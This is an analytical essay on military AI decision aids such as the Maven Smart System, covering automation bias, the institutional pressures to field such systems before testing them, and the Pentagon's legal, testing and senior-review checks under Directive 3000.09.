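# Automation bias and the pressure to field military AI before its risks are assessed

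## Military AI decision aids and the errors people make in relying on them

A military AI decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that analyses data and makes a recommendation, which a person then accepts or rejects. It may recommend a supply route, an order in which to treat the wounded or, in its most consequential use, a target. The United States has the Maven Smart System, Ukraine has Delta, and Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza. These systems differ a good deal, but *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that they are all built around software that gathers and sorts intelligence from many sources to support decisions, usually about targets.

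Military leaders tend to answer worries about AI decision aids by pointing to the person who approves each strike. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," wrote Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, in March 2026. How much protection that gives depends on how people respond to the software's advice. They may accept advice that is wrong or reject advice that is right. Psychologists have studied these errors for decades, mostly in civilian work such as flying and medicine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that there is much less research on soldiers.

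### One target's path through the Maven Smart System

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, when US drones were collecting far more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System is its best-known product: a map-based screen, built on software from the data company Palantir, that intelligence and operations staff share. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official whom Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes. Much of what outsiders know about its workings comes from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* brings together. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

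Suppose a mobile missile launcher stands beside a warehouse on the edge of a town. The targeting cycle, which runs from finding a possible target to assessing the strike, begins with sensor data. Drones and satellites film the area, radar scans it, and other equipment intercepts signals. In 2024 Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software his colleagues spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

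In the next step, detection, a computer-vision model (software that recognises objects in images) picks out the launcher in the video, and the screen shows it inside a yellow box. The box is a recommendation to treat the shape as a probable launcher, which a human analyst has to confirm or reject.

Target nomination, the proposal of a person, object or place as a target, requires more than confirming that an object is a launcher, for example. It also requires knowing exactly where the object is, whether the law permits an attack on it, and how much it matters compared with everything else on the list. Maven helps by checking a candidate against public and classified sources, including military databases, as Defense One (2026) reported. Since late 2024 it has also incorporated a language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War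 on Iran*, commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and to rank them by strategic importance. Staff decide whether to nominate each candidate the software proposes.

The user then needs a weapon to strike the launcher. An algorithm ranks the aircraft, artillery or other forces that could hit it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel before picking one. Al-Monitor (2026) described a Pentagon demonstration in which an official showed how a detected threat becomes a targeting workflow, with options laid out for a commander.

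The assurances depend on the approval step. The request moves up the chain of command inside the same software, and a commander with the authority to strike approves or rejects it. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's account of the Army's version, Maven automatically passes the target information and fire orders to the artillery units, but only "upon human approval". Nobody has to retype the coordinates, which removes one source of error but also a chance for someone to check them again.

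After the strike, sensors monitor the site and analysts judge the damage. Maven stores their assessments, and the language model can review the reports. People then decide whether to strike again, and the cycle starts over.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this sequence used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment. Its article gives figures to support the claim about speed but has no comparable measurement of the quality of judgment.

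### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure about Maven is a staffing comparison in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET brief on how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote that the corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

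Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, so the comparison is between an exercise and a war. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later dated the achievement to 2022 and credited the analysis to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory working with CSET. CSIS quotes the 2024 passage. Kahn and colleagues cite the same brief for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, but that passage compares numbers of staff. These sources repeat a single analysis, not always in the same form, and do not independently confirm it.

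The figure could still be right, and even half that saving would explain why commanders want the software. But it measures efficiency, and Probasco reports that the general who championed the project judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. The figure doesn't show how many wrong nominations a team of 20 catches compared with a staff of 2,000. Many of the 2,000 were presumably doing dispensable clerical work, though some of them may also have been in a position to notice a mistake.

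Army leaders hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Why a decision aid is not an autonomous weapon, and why it still matters

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. In the 1980s, the US military deployed the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems, which could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when operators switched them into that mode. A decision aid only makes a recommendation, which has no effect until a person acts on it.

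Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, that the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision aids. They believe decision aids have escaped scrutiny because officials assume software that only advises leaves human judgment intact.

They object that the software has already shaped the choice by the time a person sees it. The commander who approves the strike on the launcher never sees the objects that the detector missed. She sees the launcher near the top of a list because an algorithm ranked it there, and she chooses among strike options that another algorithm selected. In a similar case described by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a target is about to move, so an analyst asks for new options using only the forces already on station. The system proposes a weapon with a larger blast radius and gives a new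 estimate of the harm to civilians. A commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the added danger to people nearby. They are making a real and grave decision, but it depends on the software's estimate, which they may have no independent way to check under time pressure.

The same argument could be made against human staffs, who also filter, rank and summarise information before a commander sees it, so someone frames the choice with or without software. Staffs also make mistakes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombings of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the Kunduz hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. The important question is whether people doubt advice from software as much as its error rate warrants.

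### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and calibrated reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for oneself. The term came out of aviation research. Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, wrote a 1996 chapter on people and automated decision aids that later authors cite as a founding text. Airlines and regulators had automated cockpits to reduce human error. Skitka argued in *Automation*, her final report to NASA on their joint work, that the aids might create new kinds of error rather than simply remove old ones. In a later definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, Mosier and colleagues describe people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant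 information seeking and processing".

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong. Suppose the yellow box surrounds a water tanker and the label reads "launcher". The analyst confirms the label even though the video shows people filling buckets from the vehicle. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no alert. Suppose the launcher is real, but the warehouse beside it now serves as a clinic, which the database does not list. The video shows ambulances coming and going, but the officer preparing the strike raises no concern because the software gave no warning about protected sites.

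One of the experiments in Skitka's report counted both the events people missed when an automated aid failed to prompt them and the times they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid failed to prompt them when it should have. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of those six events on average, while students without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.9 times on average. Almost a quarter followed it all six times. Still, the group with the aid did better over the whole session, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84. An aid can therefore improve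 overall results while causing new errors where it fails, and an institution that looks only at total output may not notice those errors. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, so their error rates should not be applied to trained officers.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of algorithmic advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. They add that a person cannot rely too heavily on software and be averse to it at the same time, but that curing one failing need not produce the other, because a person without automation bias may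 simply be using the software well.

Using a decision aid well means calibrated reliance, or following it about as often as its accuracy in the present conditions justifies. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that a detection algorithm performed worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they knew it could do better, so they went back to the developers to improve it across different kinds of weather. A calibrated user would trust its detections less in the meantime. But users also have to reject the right labels. If a detector is wrong one time in ten, an analyst who rejects one label in ten at random matches its accuracy but still accepts about nine-tenths of its errors.

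### What prior assessment could measure

To rely on a decision aid appropriately, users need knowledge that they cannot get from its screen. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a medical review, concludes from older research on automation that people need to understand what a system can and cannot do, and that simply raising their trust in it does not help. In a military setting, that knowledge should come from test and evaluation, the trials that establish whether a system works as intended in the conditions of its use, before the system is fielded, that is, given to units for real operations.

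Trials of the software alone would measure the detector's error rate without accounting for the person using it. CSET has recommended that commanders consider the capabilities and limits of the operator and the software as a single system, that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations, and that units be certified regularly. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to do this, since they control how their people train and how they test equipment. She does not oppose automation, and points out that US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely than they can. But she argues that placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security unless somebody has worked out what that person adds.

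Suppose a targeting cell receives 1,000 nominations, of which 50 are wrong. If the reviewers catch 90% of the wrong ones, they approve five bad targets. If they accept wrong advice about two-thirds of the time, as Skitka's students did, they approve about 33. The software is the same in both cases, and so is the official description of a human making the final decision. To learn which figure is closer to the truth, an armed force has to test the people and the software together, with errors planted among the recommendations, and count how many the reviewers approve. If it fields the system without that assessment, it is relying on an untested human check.

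## Why armed forces field AI before assessing its risks

An armed force that wants to know how its people will use a decision aid has to run trials before fielding it. In the meantime, commanders go without a tool that might save time and lives, and a rival may already be using something similar. The delay is worthwhile only if the trials have a good chance of finding a flaw that would do a lot of harm. Several pressures distort how armed forces weigh the delay against that harm, mostly by making early use look more valuable or by hiding part of the harm.

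### The arithmetic of waiting

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, sets out the choice. Let b be the benefit that a new aid brings each month and T the number of months an assessment takes, so that waiting costs b·T. Let p be the chance that the aid has a serious flaw, d the chance that the assessment finds it, and L the harm the flaw does if nobody catches it. Waiting avoids an expected harm of p·d·L, so fielding first pays if

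b·T > p·d·L

Suppose the assessment lasts six months (T = 6) and each month of using the system brings one unit of benefit (b = 1). The chance of a serious flaw is 20% (p = 0.2), the assessment would find such a flaw 70% of the time (d = 0.7), and the flaw would do 60 units of harm (L = 60), equal to the benefit of 60 months' use. Waiting gives up 6 units of benefit and avoids an expected 8.4 units of harm (0.2 × 0.7 × 60), so the armed force should wait.

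But an institution may count only 40 percent of the harm, because the rest falls on outsiders or arrives after the responsible officials have moved on. It then weighs about 3.4 in avoided harm against a loss of 6 from assessing first, so it fields the system before assessing it. With these numbers, an institution will do this whenever it counts less than about 71 percent of the harm, even if nobody is reckless or misreads the evidence.

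The numbers are invented, and modest changes to them can reverse the result. For example, if the assessment finds flaws only half the time, waiting is no better or worse than fielding first, even when the institution counts all the harm.

### Fear of a rival's lead

Speakers at a July 2023 hearing on battlefield AI, held by a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, repeatedly expressed worry about China (House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024). Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told members that the country that integrates new technology into warfighting most rapidly and effectively wins. He estimated that China's armed forces spent 1 to 2 percent of their budget on AI, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 percent for the Pentagon. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, had made a similar comparison in his opening remarks. When another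 member pointed to the huge investments by private American companies, Wang agreed but said the military gap remained.

This fear raises b, because each month without the tool seems to let the rival pull ahead. It also makes one side's caution depend on the other's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works out how far such a contest can erode precautions.

In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with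 e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and when it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. The extra risk costs it something only if it wins, which happens one time in n when there are n equal teams, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop trimming when gain and cost balance, which gives

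s = μ/(e·n)

or complete safety if μ is at least e·n.

With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is one half. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. If the two enemies become half as hostile, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. More surprisingly, information increases the risk. When two bitter enemies each know their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its margin over the runner-up, so a close race is more dangerous.

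Targeting software fits this model loosely. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind a race with one decisive prize, though they think the model can apply to other technologies where arriving first brings a large advantage. An army that fields a decision aid a year late may not lose anything decisive, and it can copy what worked. But the model still applies to precautions, which each side trims a little in response to the other until both run a risk that neither would have accepted without a rival. The Pentagon likewise wrote in its AI strategy of January 2026 that "this transformation is a race", a line Courtney (2026) quotes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for military programme managers.

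### Benefits now, harms later and to other people

When software lets 20 people do the targeting work of a much larger staff, a commander can see the saving in the first week. A wrong target nomination is discovered only if somebody investigates the strike, perhaps months later. The error usually harms people other than the officials who bought the software and the analysts who used it.

There is a good objection to this account. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear risk, points out that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly. The article adds that fear of being unable to validate AI fully has been a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military. Armies have good reason to look for faults that would lose them a battle. The objection is weaker for a fault that leaves a targeting cell as fast as before but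 adds a few strikes on the wrong buildings, because the cell would still look successful by the measures its commander sees every day.

The people who chose a military system may escape blame even when its failure kills members of their own armed force. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces several accidents back through the design and purchase of the software involved. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers for mismanaging the navigation system, but did not hold the organisations and officials behind its software accountable. The 153-page official report on the *Vincennes* shootdown refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times, by Ding's count, but never mentions RCA, the company that developed the Aegis system.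 Ding explains that military operators typically staff boards of inquiry and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

An official who expects the crew to take the blame has less reason to count the whole of L.

### Budgets, careers and money already spent

The 2026 strategy also rewards adoption directly and treats adoption rates as "decisive variables" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). Leaders of its priority projects must show senior officials progress every month, and each military department and command had 30 days to name at least three more projects, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). Courtney notes that exercises without meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

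A programme manager could present a careful trial as progress, but the trial might show that operators approve a third of the wrong targets, which would give superiors a reason to delay the project. A manager who shows them a faster screen instead gives them no such reason, and will probably look better over a career of two- or three-year postings. The consequences of any flaw may not appear until a successor has taken over.

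Money already spent adds to the pressure. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army Research Laboratory, tested an early interface for the Patriot air-defence system and found it so prone to error that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army did not fix it. "They had already spent all this money on it, and so they fielded it," Hawley told Ding. This sunk cost should have no bearing on whether the interface is fit to use, but it matters to the people who would have to explain the waste. In the model, d must therefore be the chance that an assessment finds a flaw *and* somebody then fixes it.

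### Suppliers' interests and suppliers' pace

Wang, who gave Congress the figures on Chinese spending, also urged the Pentagon to make more use of its fastest ways of buying technology. His company had secured $250 million in Pentagon funding, Defense News reported in its account of the hearing. Lawmakers were therefore hearing about the danger of delay from someone who stood to gain from faster purchases, though that does not make his figures wrong.

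He did, however, call test and evaluation one of the most important ways to make sure that AI models are accurate and reliable, and mentioned that Scale AI had built a platform for evaluating language models. A supplier that sells evaluations can profit from assessment as well as from speed. Ding argues that older defence contractors, by contrast, use their ties to politicians and officials to protect lucrative contracts based on slow, sequential development, because a change of method might let in competitors.

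The pace of commercial AI development adds to the pressure to skip assessments, even where nobody is lobbying. Officials must authorise software before it can run on a military network, which Courtney says routinely takes three to six months or longer. The 2026 strategy sets a target of having the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A six-month assessment may describe a version that the supplier has already replaced. Testers then have to decide how much of their evidence still applies to the new version, and the people waiting for it can argue for skipping the next assessment.

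### How late testing leaves flaws in place

Longer testing before fielding may not be enough to prevent accidents. The accidents in Ding's history involved systems that had gone through long, formal development, and he attributes much of the trouble to testing with users too late.

Military software has typically followed a waterfall model. Officials write down the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it near the end. Ding identifies three ways this order produces accidents. Designers who never watch operators at work build confusing screens and controls. They also fail to foresee how people will use the system in the field. And by the time operators find a hazard, the design is so far advanced that fixing it would cost too much. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that mattered for safety came at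 the concept stage.

The *McCain*'s navigation system illustrates all three. The Navy announced the contract in 2008 and went ahead with the modernisation without consulting its own experts on human factors. The designers replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens. The ship's captain could not understand some of the automatic functions during sea trials, so he got used to running the system in a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards. In that mode, crew members at different stations could take over the steering, and on the day of the collision they lost track of who controlled which propeller. The Navy surveyed its crews about the system only after the collision, and they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

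Ding contrasts his account with two older theories. Normal accident theory holds that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly linked, that accidents are inevitable. Research on high-reliability organisations holds that a good safety culture and experienced crews can prevent them. Both theories explain part of what happened on the *McCain*, whose crew was tired and poorly trained. But both begin their analysis after the system enters service. Ding argues that by then the contractor and the procurement office have already made the choices that set the crew up to fail.

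His counter-example is Kessel Run, a US Air Force unit that builds software in short cycles with constant advice from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, its flight-planning tool began to fail under a load it was not designed for. Engineers worked with users in the air operations centre and made several fixes within 12 hours. The military planned and directed 2,627 flights during the operation.

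Three accidents and one success cannot show how often either method leads to disaster. Ding chose the accidents because they were typical cases for the rival theories. That makes them a fair test of his explanation, but it leaves out the many waterfall systems that never killed anyone. He also concedes that the evidence of Kessel Run's success comes from a single mission, where a software failure might have left an aircraft without a refuelling tanker or forced it to land in the wrong country. He thinks continuous delivery may be the wrong approach for nuclear command and control.

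Still, Ding's evidence implies that assessment before fielding should include work with operators early in development, when the design is easier to change. A trial at the end can find a fault without leading to a fix. The Pentagon has had a procurement route for iterative software for several years, but only about 85 of some 2,000 programmes were using it in 2025, according to an expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts*. Ding also warns that officials usually promote iterative methods for their efficiency and say less about safety, and a team can release software every two weeks without ever measuring how many wrong recommendations its users accept.

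### The case for speed

Advocates of early fielding have a humanitarian argument. Armies already make targeting mistakes without AI. If a decision aid would prevent some of them, people die during the months of assessment who would otherwise have lived. Investigators cannot name these victims because nobody can say which strikes the missing software would have stopped, so they can be as easy to overlook as the victims of hasty fielding.

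War increases the pressure to field AI before assessing it. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) concludes that rapid adaptation of drones, command systems and logistics has proved critical to battlefield success. In the model, a war that doubles the monthly benefit raises the benefit lost by waiting from 6 to 12, above the 8.4 that assessment saves, so even an institution that counts all the harm should field first. The Defense Innovation Board (2019), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, went further and called speed and cycle time the most important metrics for managing software. In its view, rules and habits that slow fielding weaken national security and expose the country to risk.

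Advocates of early fielding can also doubt that a delay would reveal much about the risks. Laboratory trials miss conditions in the field. Ding describes trials of the Aegis system in which threats came only from a predictable area and crews could work out roughly when a test attack was due. Machine-learned software is even harder to inspect. The National Academies warn that reviews of design and code may provide little evidence about whether a machine-learned component is safe, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training that reviewers cannot interpret. If an assessment is unlikely to find a system's faults, waiting for it gains little, whereas using the system teaches armed forces things that planners did not foresee. The Hudson Institute's *Software Defines Tactics* argues that the Pentagon cannot rely on requirements and specifications alone to work out how its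 future forces should fight, and that software should let tactics evolve.

Finally, Haniyeh Mahmoudian, an AI ethicist at the software company DataRobot, told the 2023 hearing that slow procurement was one of the obstacles to adopting AI, and that long procurement cycles "can lead to obsolete AI tools" (Mahmoudian, 2023, *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian*). Data change over time, so a model that waits too long to be fielded needs retraining before anyone uses it.

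These arguments are serious, and some are right about particular cases. It may well make sense to field a simple detector that warns troops of incoming drones before studies of it are finished. But war raises the harm as well as the benefit. A targeting cell that handles twice as many nominations also has twice as many chances to approve a wrong one. If benefit and harm both double, waiting gives up 12 in benefit and avoids 16.8 in harm, so it is still the better choice. War strengthens the case for fielding first when the benefit grows faster than the harm, as it might for a defensive system under daily attack.

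The complaint about procurement also conflates delay from contract negotiations, which reveal nothing about the software's errors, with delay from evaluation. In the same passage of her testimony, Mahmoudian asked for faster buying together with proper evaluation, and she told members that standard procedures would make evaluation much quicker. In Courtney's example of wasted effort, the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures and the Navy wants to adapt it for ship turbines. The Navy's testers start again, with no obligation even to read the Air Force's results. Shared standards of evidence would shorten T without lowering d. The remedy for unrealistic trials is to put operators under the time pressure they would face in the field.

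### Whether use teaches what assessment would have taught

Learning from use could make prior assessment unnecessary. Suppose there is a probability q that users of an untested aid notice its flaw and get it fixed before it does harm. Waiting then avoids only p·d·(1 − q)·L. With the earlier numbers, fielding first becomes the better choice once q exceeds about 29 percent.

Soldiers reported a detection algorithm's trouble with changing weather during a series of exercises, where somebody knows what is really on the range. In a war, an analyst who confirms a water tanker as a launcher may see it burn on the video feed and log a successful strike. The record looks the same as it would for a correct decision, so the unit doesn't learn from the error.

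The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, shows how long a system's dangers can go unrecognized after it enters use. An operator confirmed the machine's actions, and the maker treated that person as a guarantee of safety. When patients began to suffer severe burns, hospitals dismissed the possibility of machine error and the maker insisted that overdoses were impossible. Six overdoses, three of them fatal, had occurred by the time a sustained investigation found the software flaws, according to Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026). A targeting cell would often have much less evidence of error than these peacetime hospitals, where the injuries were visible on patients' bodies.

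Timing makes the problem worse. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an early period of hype in which people believe a technology works better than it does and so become less likely to look for errors. Later the gap can reverse, and people trust the technology less than it deserves. If that pattern holds, learning through use relies on operators' vigilance at the very stage when they are least vigilant. (The psychology of why operators miss errors is a subject in itself.)

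Even when people notice a flaw in a system, somebody must have the authority, the money and the contract to fix it. Ding writes that operators and pilots already knew about most of the Patriot missile system's difficulties in telling friend from foe before it shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

### Fielding to a few units first

An armed force can give the aid to a few units first, watch them closely and expand its use only if the results are good, instead of giving it to every unit now or withholding it from all of them for six months. A set of concept papers from the Defense Innovation Board (2019) recommends much the same for all software programmes, which should start small and build on success "or be terminated quickly". An acquisition expert whom Ding quotes thinks the Navy should have tried the *McCain*'s navigation system on smaller ships first.

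The illustrative model can show when this helps. Suppose one-fifth of the force uses the aid during the six-month assessment, gaining one-fifth of the benefit and, if the aid is flawed, suffering one-fifth of the harm. Any flaw the assessment misses goes on to do its full harm.

| Choice | Benefit lost by waiting | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field to everyone now, without assessment | 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
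| Assess for six months, then field | 6.0 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Field to one-fifth; assessment finds 70% of flaws | 4.8 | 5.3 | 10.1 |
| Field to one-fifth; assessment finds 90% of flaws | 4.8 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

In the third row, limited use reveals nothing extra, so it cannot beat the better of the other two choices. In the fourth row, it is the best choice because real use exposes flaws that a test range would miss. It could also be the best choice if commanders picked first units whose mistakes would do little damage. A corps might start with supply routes, or with nominations in open desert that a second team checks by hand, and leave the launcher beside the warehouse for later.

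The value of a pilot therefore depends on what it records. Before it starts, evaluators have to decide what error rate would stop the expansion. They then have to compare a sample of the aid's recommendations with the truth, including some that operators accepted without complaint. The trial also needs limits on where the aid's output can go. *The DoD's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* warns that in networks of interdependent systems, one line of faulty code can have consequences across the joint force. A headquarters that tries out a nomination list that six others can read and act on has fielded the list to all seven.

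## The checks required before fielding, and how the Pentagon has loosened them

Before US troops receive a new weapon, lawyers must review it and testers must try it out. If the weapon can choose its own targets, three senior officials may also have to approve it. Commanders must then plan for the harm their operations could do to civilians. Congress wrote some of these requirements into law, but the Pentagon set the rest itself and can waive or rewrite them on its own authority. Since 2025, its leaders have set out to do both.

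The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, revised in 2023, contains most of the rules for weapons with some autonomy. It requires a weapon's design to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when people use force with it, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. This standard is looser than requiring a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the revision that the original version did not require one either.

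### Legal review

Lawyers first examine a weapon's design and intended use to determine whether it is lawful to use at all. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual directs them to ask whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether a specific rule prohibits it. Under the directive, the military department that wants to buy or modify the weapon must arrange the review. If the weapon needs senior approval, the lawyers carry out a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

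Their opinion matters because the directive tells departments to support only weapons that are consistent with the law. But it covers the weapon, not any particular strike. A missile may pass review easily, and using it to attack the launcher beside the warehouse may still be unlawful because the expected harm to patients in the clinic next door is excessive. A review of the missile also does not measure how often the software that proposed the target mistakes a water tanker for a launcher.

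### Test and evaluation

Test and evaluation has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its design requirements while they can still change it fairly cheaply. In operational testing, troops use it under realistic conditions. The directive requires both stages for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever procurement route the Pentagon uses, and further tests when the software changes. The trials must include opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.

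The military department that owns the weapon runs these trials. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the developmental stage. A separate office, headed by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for the operational stage and approves the test plans of major programmes and any others on its oversight list.

The test office's evaluation can embarrass the people running a programme but cannot block fielding. A federal statute bars major weapons programmes from full production until operational testing is complete, but it leaves officials to decide what to do about a bad result.

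These rules also cover the people who will use the weapon. The directive counts human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. Departments must certify that operators have learned what the system can do, and the screen or controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand. A conscientious tester could read these clauses as requiring tests of people and software together, but the directive doesn't name a measure for those tests, such as the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept.

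### Why Maven's accuracy figures don't settle how well Maven works

The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from a comparison with soldiers, who correctly identified a tank in various kinds of images 84 percent of the time. Maven's software managed about 60 percent, and only 30 percent in snow. York (2024) reported these figures in *NYT*, an April 2024 article for the *Kyiv Independent*, and credited them to Bloomberg. York does not say how many images the comparison used or how often the soldiers or the software mistook something else for a tank. The figures are also more than two years old, and CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

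Older figures for Maven's accuracy appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 percent accuracy a week after its first combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's 2026 review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

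Both could be true if they measure different things. Suppose a drone films 100 vehicles, and the software draws boxes around 80 of them and around 90 bushes, sheds and shadows. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 53 percent of its boxes are wrong. A commander who hears only the first number will expect a much better tool than the one the analyst is using.

Even complete performance figures for the software would not measure how well a targeting cell performs with it. Suppose there are 100 tanks, of which the software finds 60 and an analyst working alone would find 84. If she searches every image herself and also checks the boxes the software draws, and her misses are unrelated to the software's, together they overlook only 16 percent of the 40 tanks the software missed. That is about six tanks, so they find 94. If she looks only inside the boxes and recognises 84 percent of the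 tanks there, they find 50, compared with the 84 she would have found alone.

| How the analyst works | Tanks found out of 100, ordinary conditions | Tanks found out of 100, snow |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, searching every image | 84 | 84 |
| Searching every image and checking the boxes | 94 | 89 |
| Looking only inside the boxes | 50 | 25 |

The snow column makes the generous assumption that snow does not affect the analyst. The table also generously assumes that she and the software miss targets independently, though the same camouflage net may fool both. It leaves out false alarms, which matter more than misses to the people in the water tanker. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An analyst who works like that adds nothing to the software's accuracy, however good she is at spotting targets.

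The comparison with unaided analysts can be unfair to the software too. If analysts have time to watch only a tenth of the footage, they will find about eight of the 100 tanks, while software that scans all of it finds 60. Kraus also describes an early raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. To find out whether a cell does better with Maven, testers would have to give whole cells a realistic workload, with and without the software, and count the targets they miss and the wrong ones they approve.

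### Senior review of autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon may need senior officials' approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

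The directive lists what they must verify. Before development, they must verify, among other things, that the design limits where and for how long the weapon can attack and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly and that operators have adequate training. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail.

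A department may not go ahead without these approvals, but the review has large exceptions. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, do not need it. Neither do supervised systems, such as Patriot and Aegis in their automatic modes, that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles and other objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

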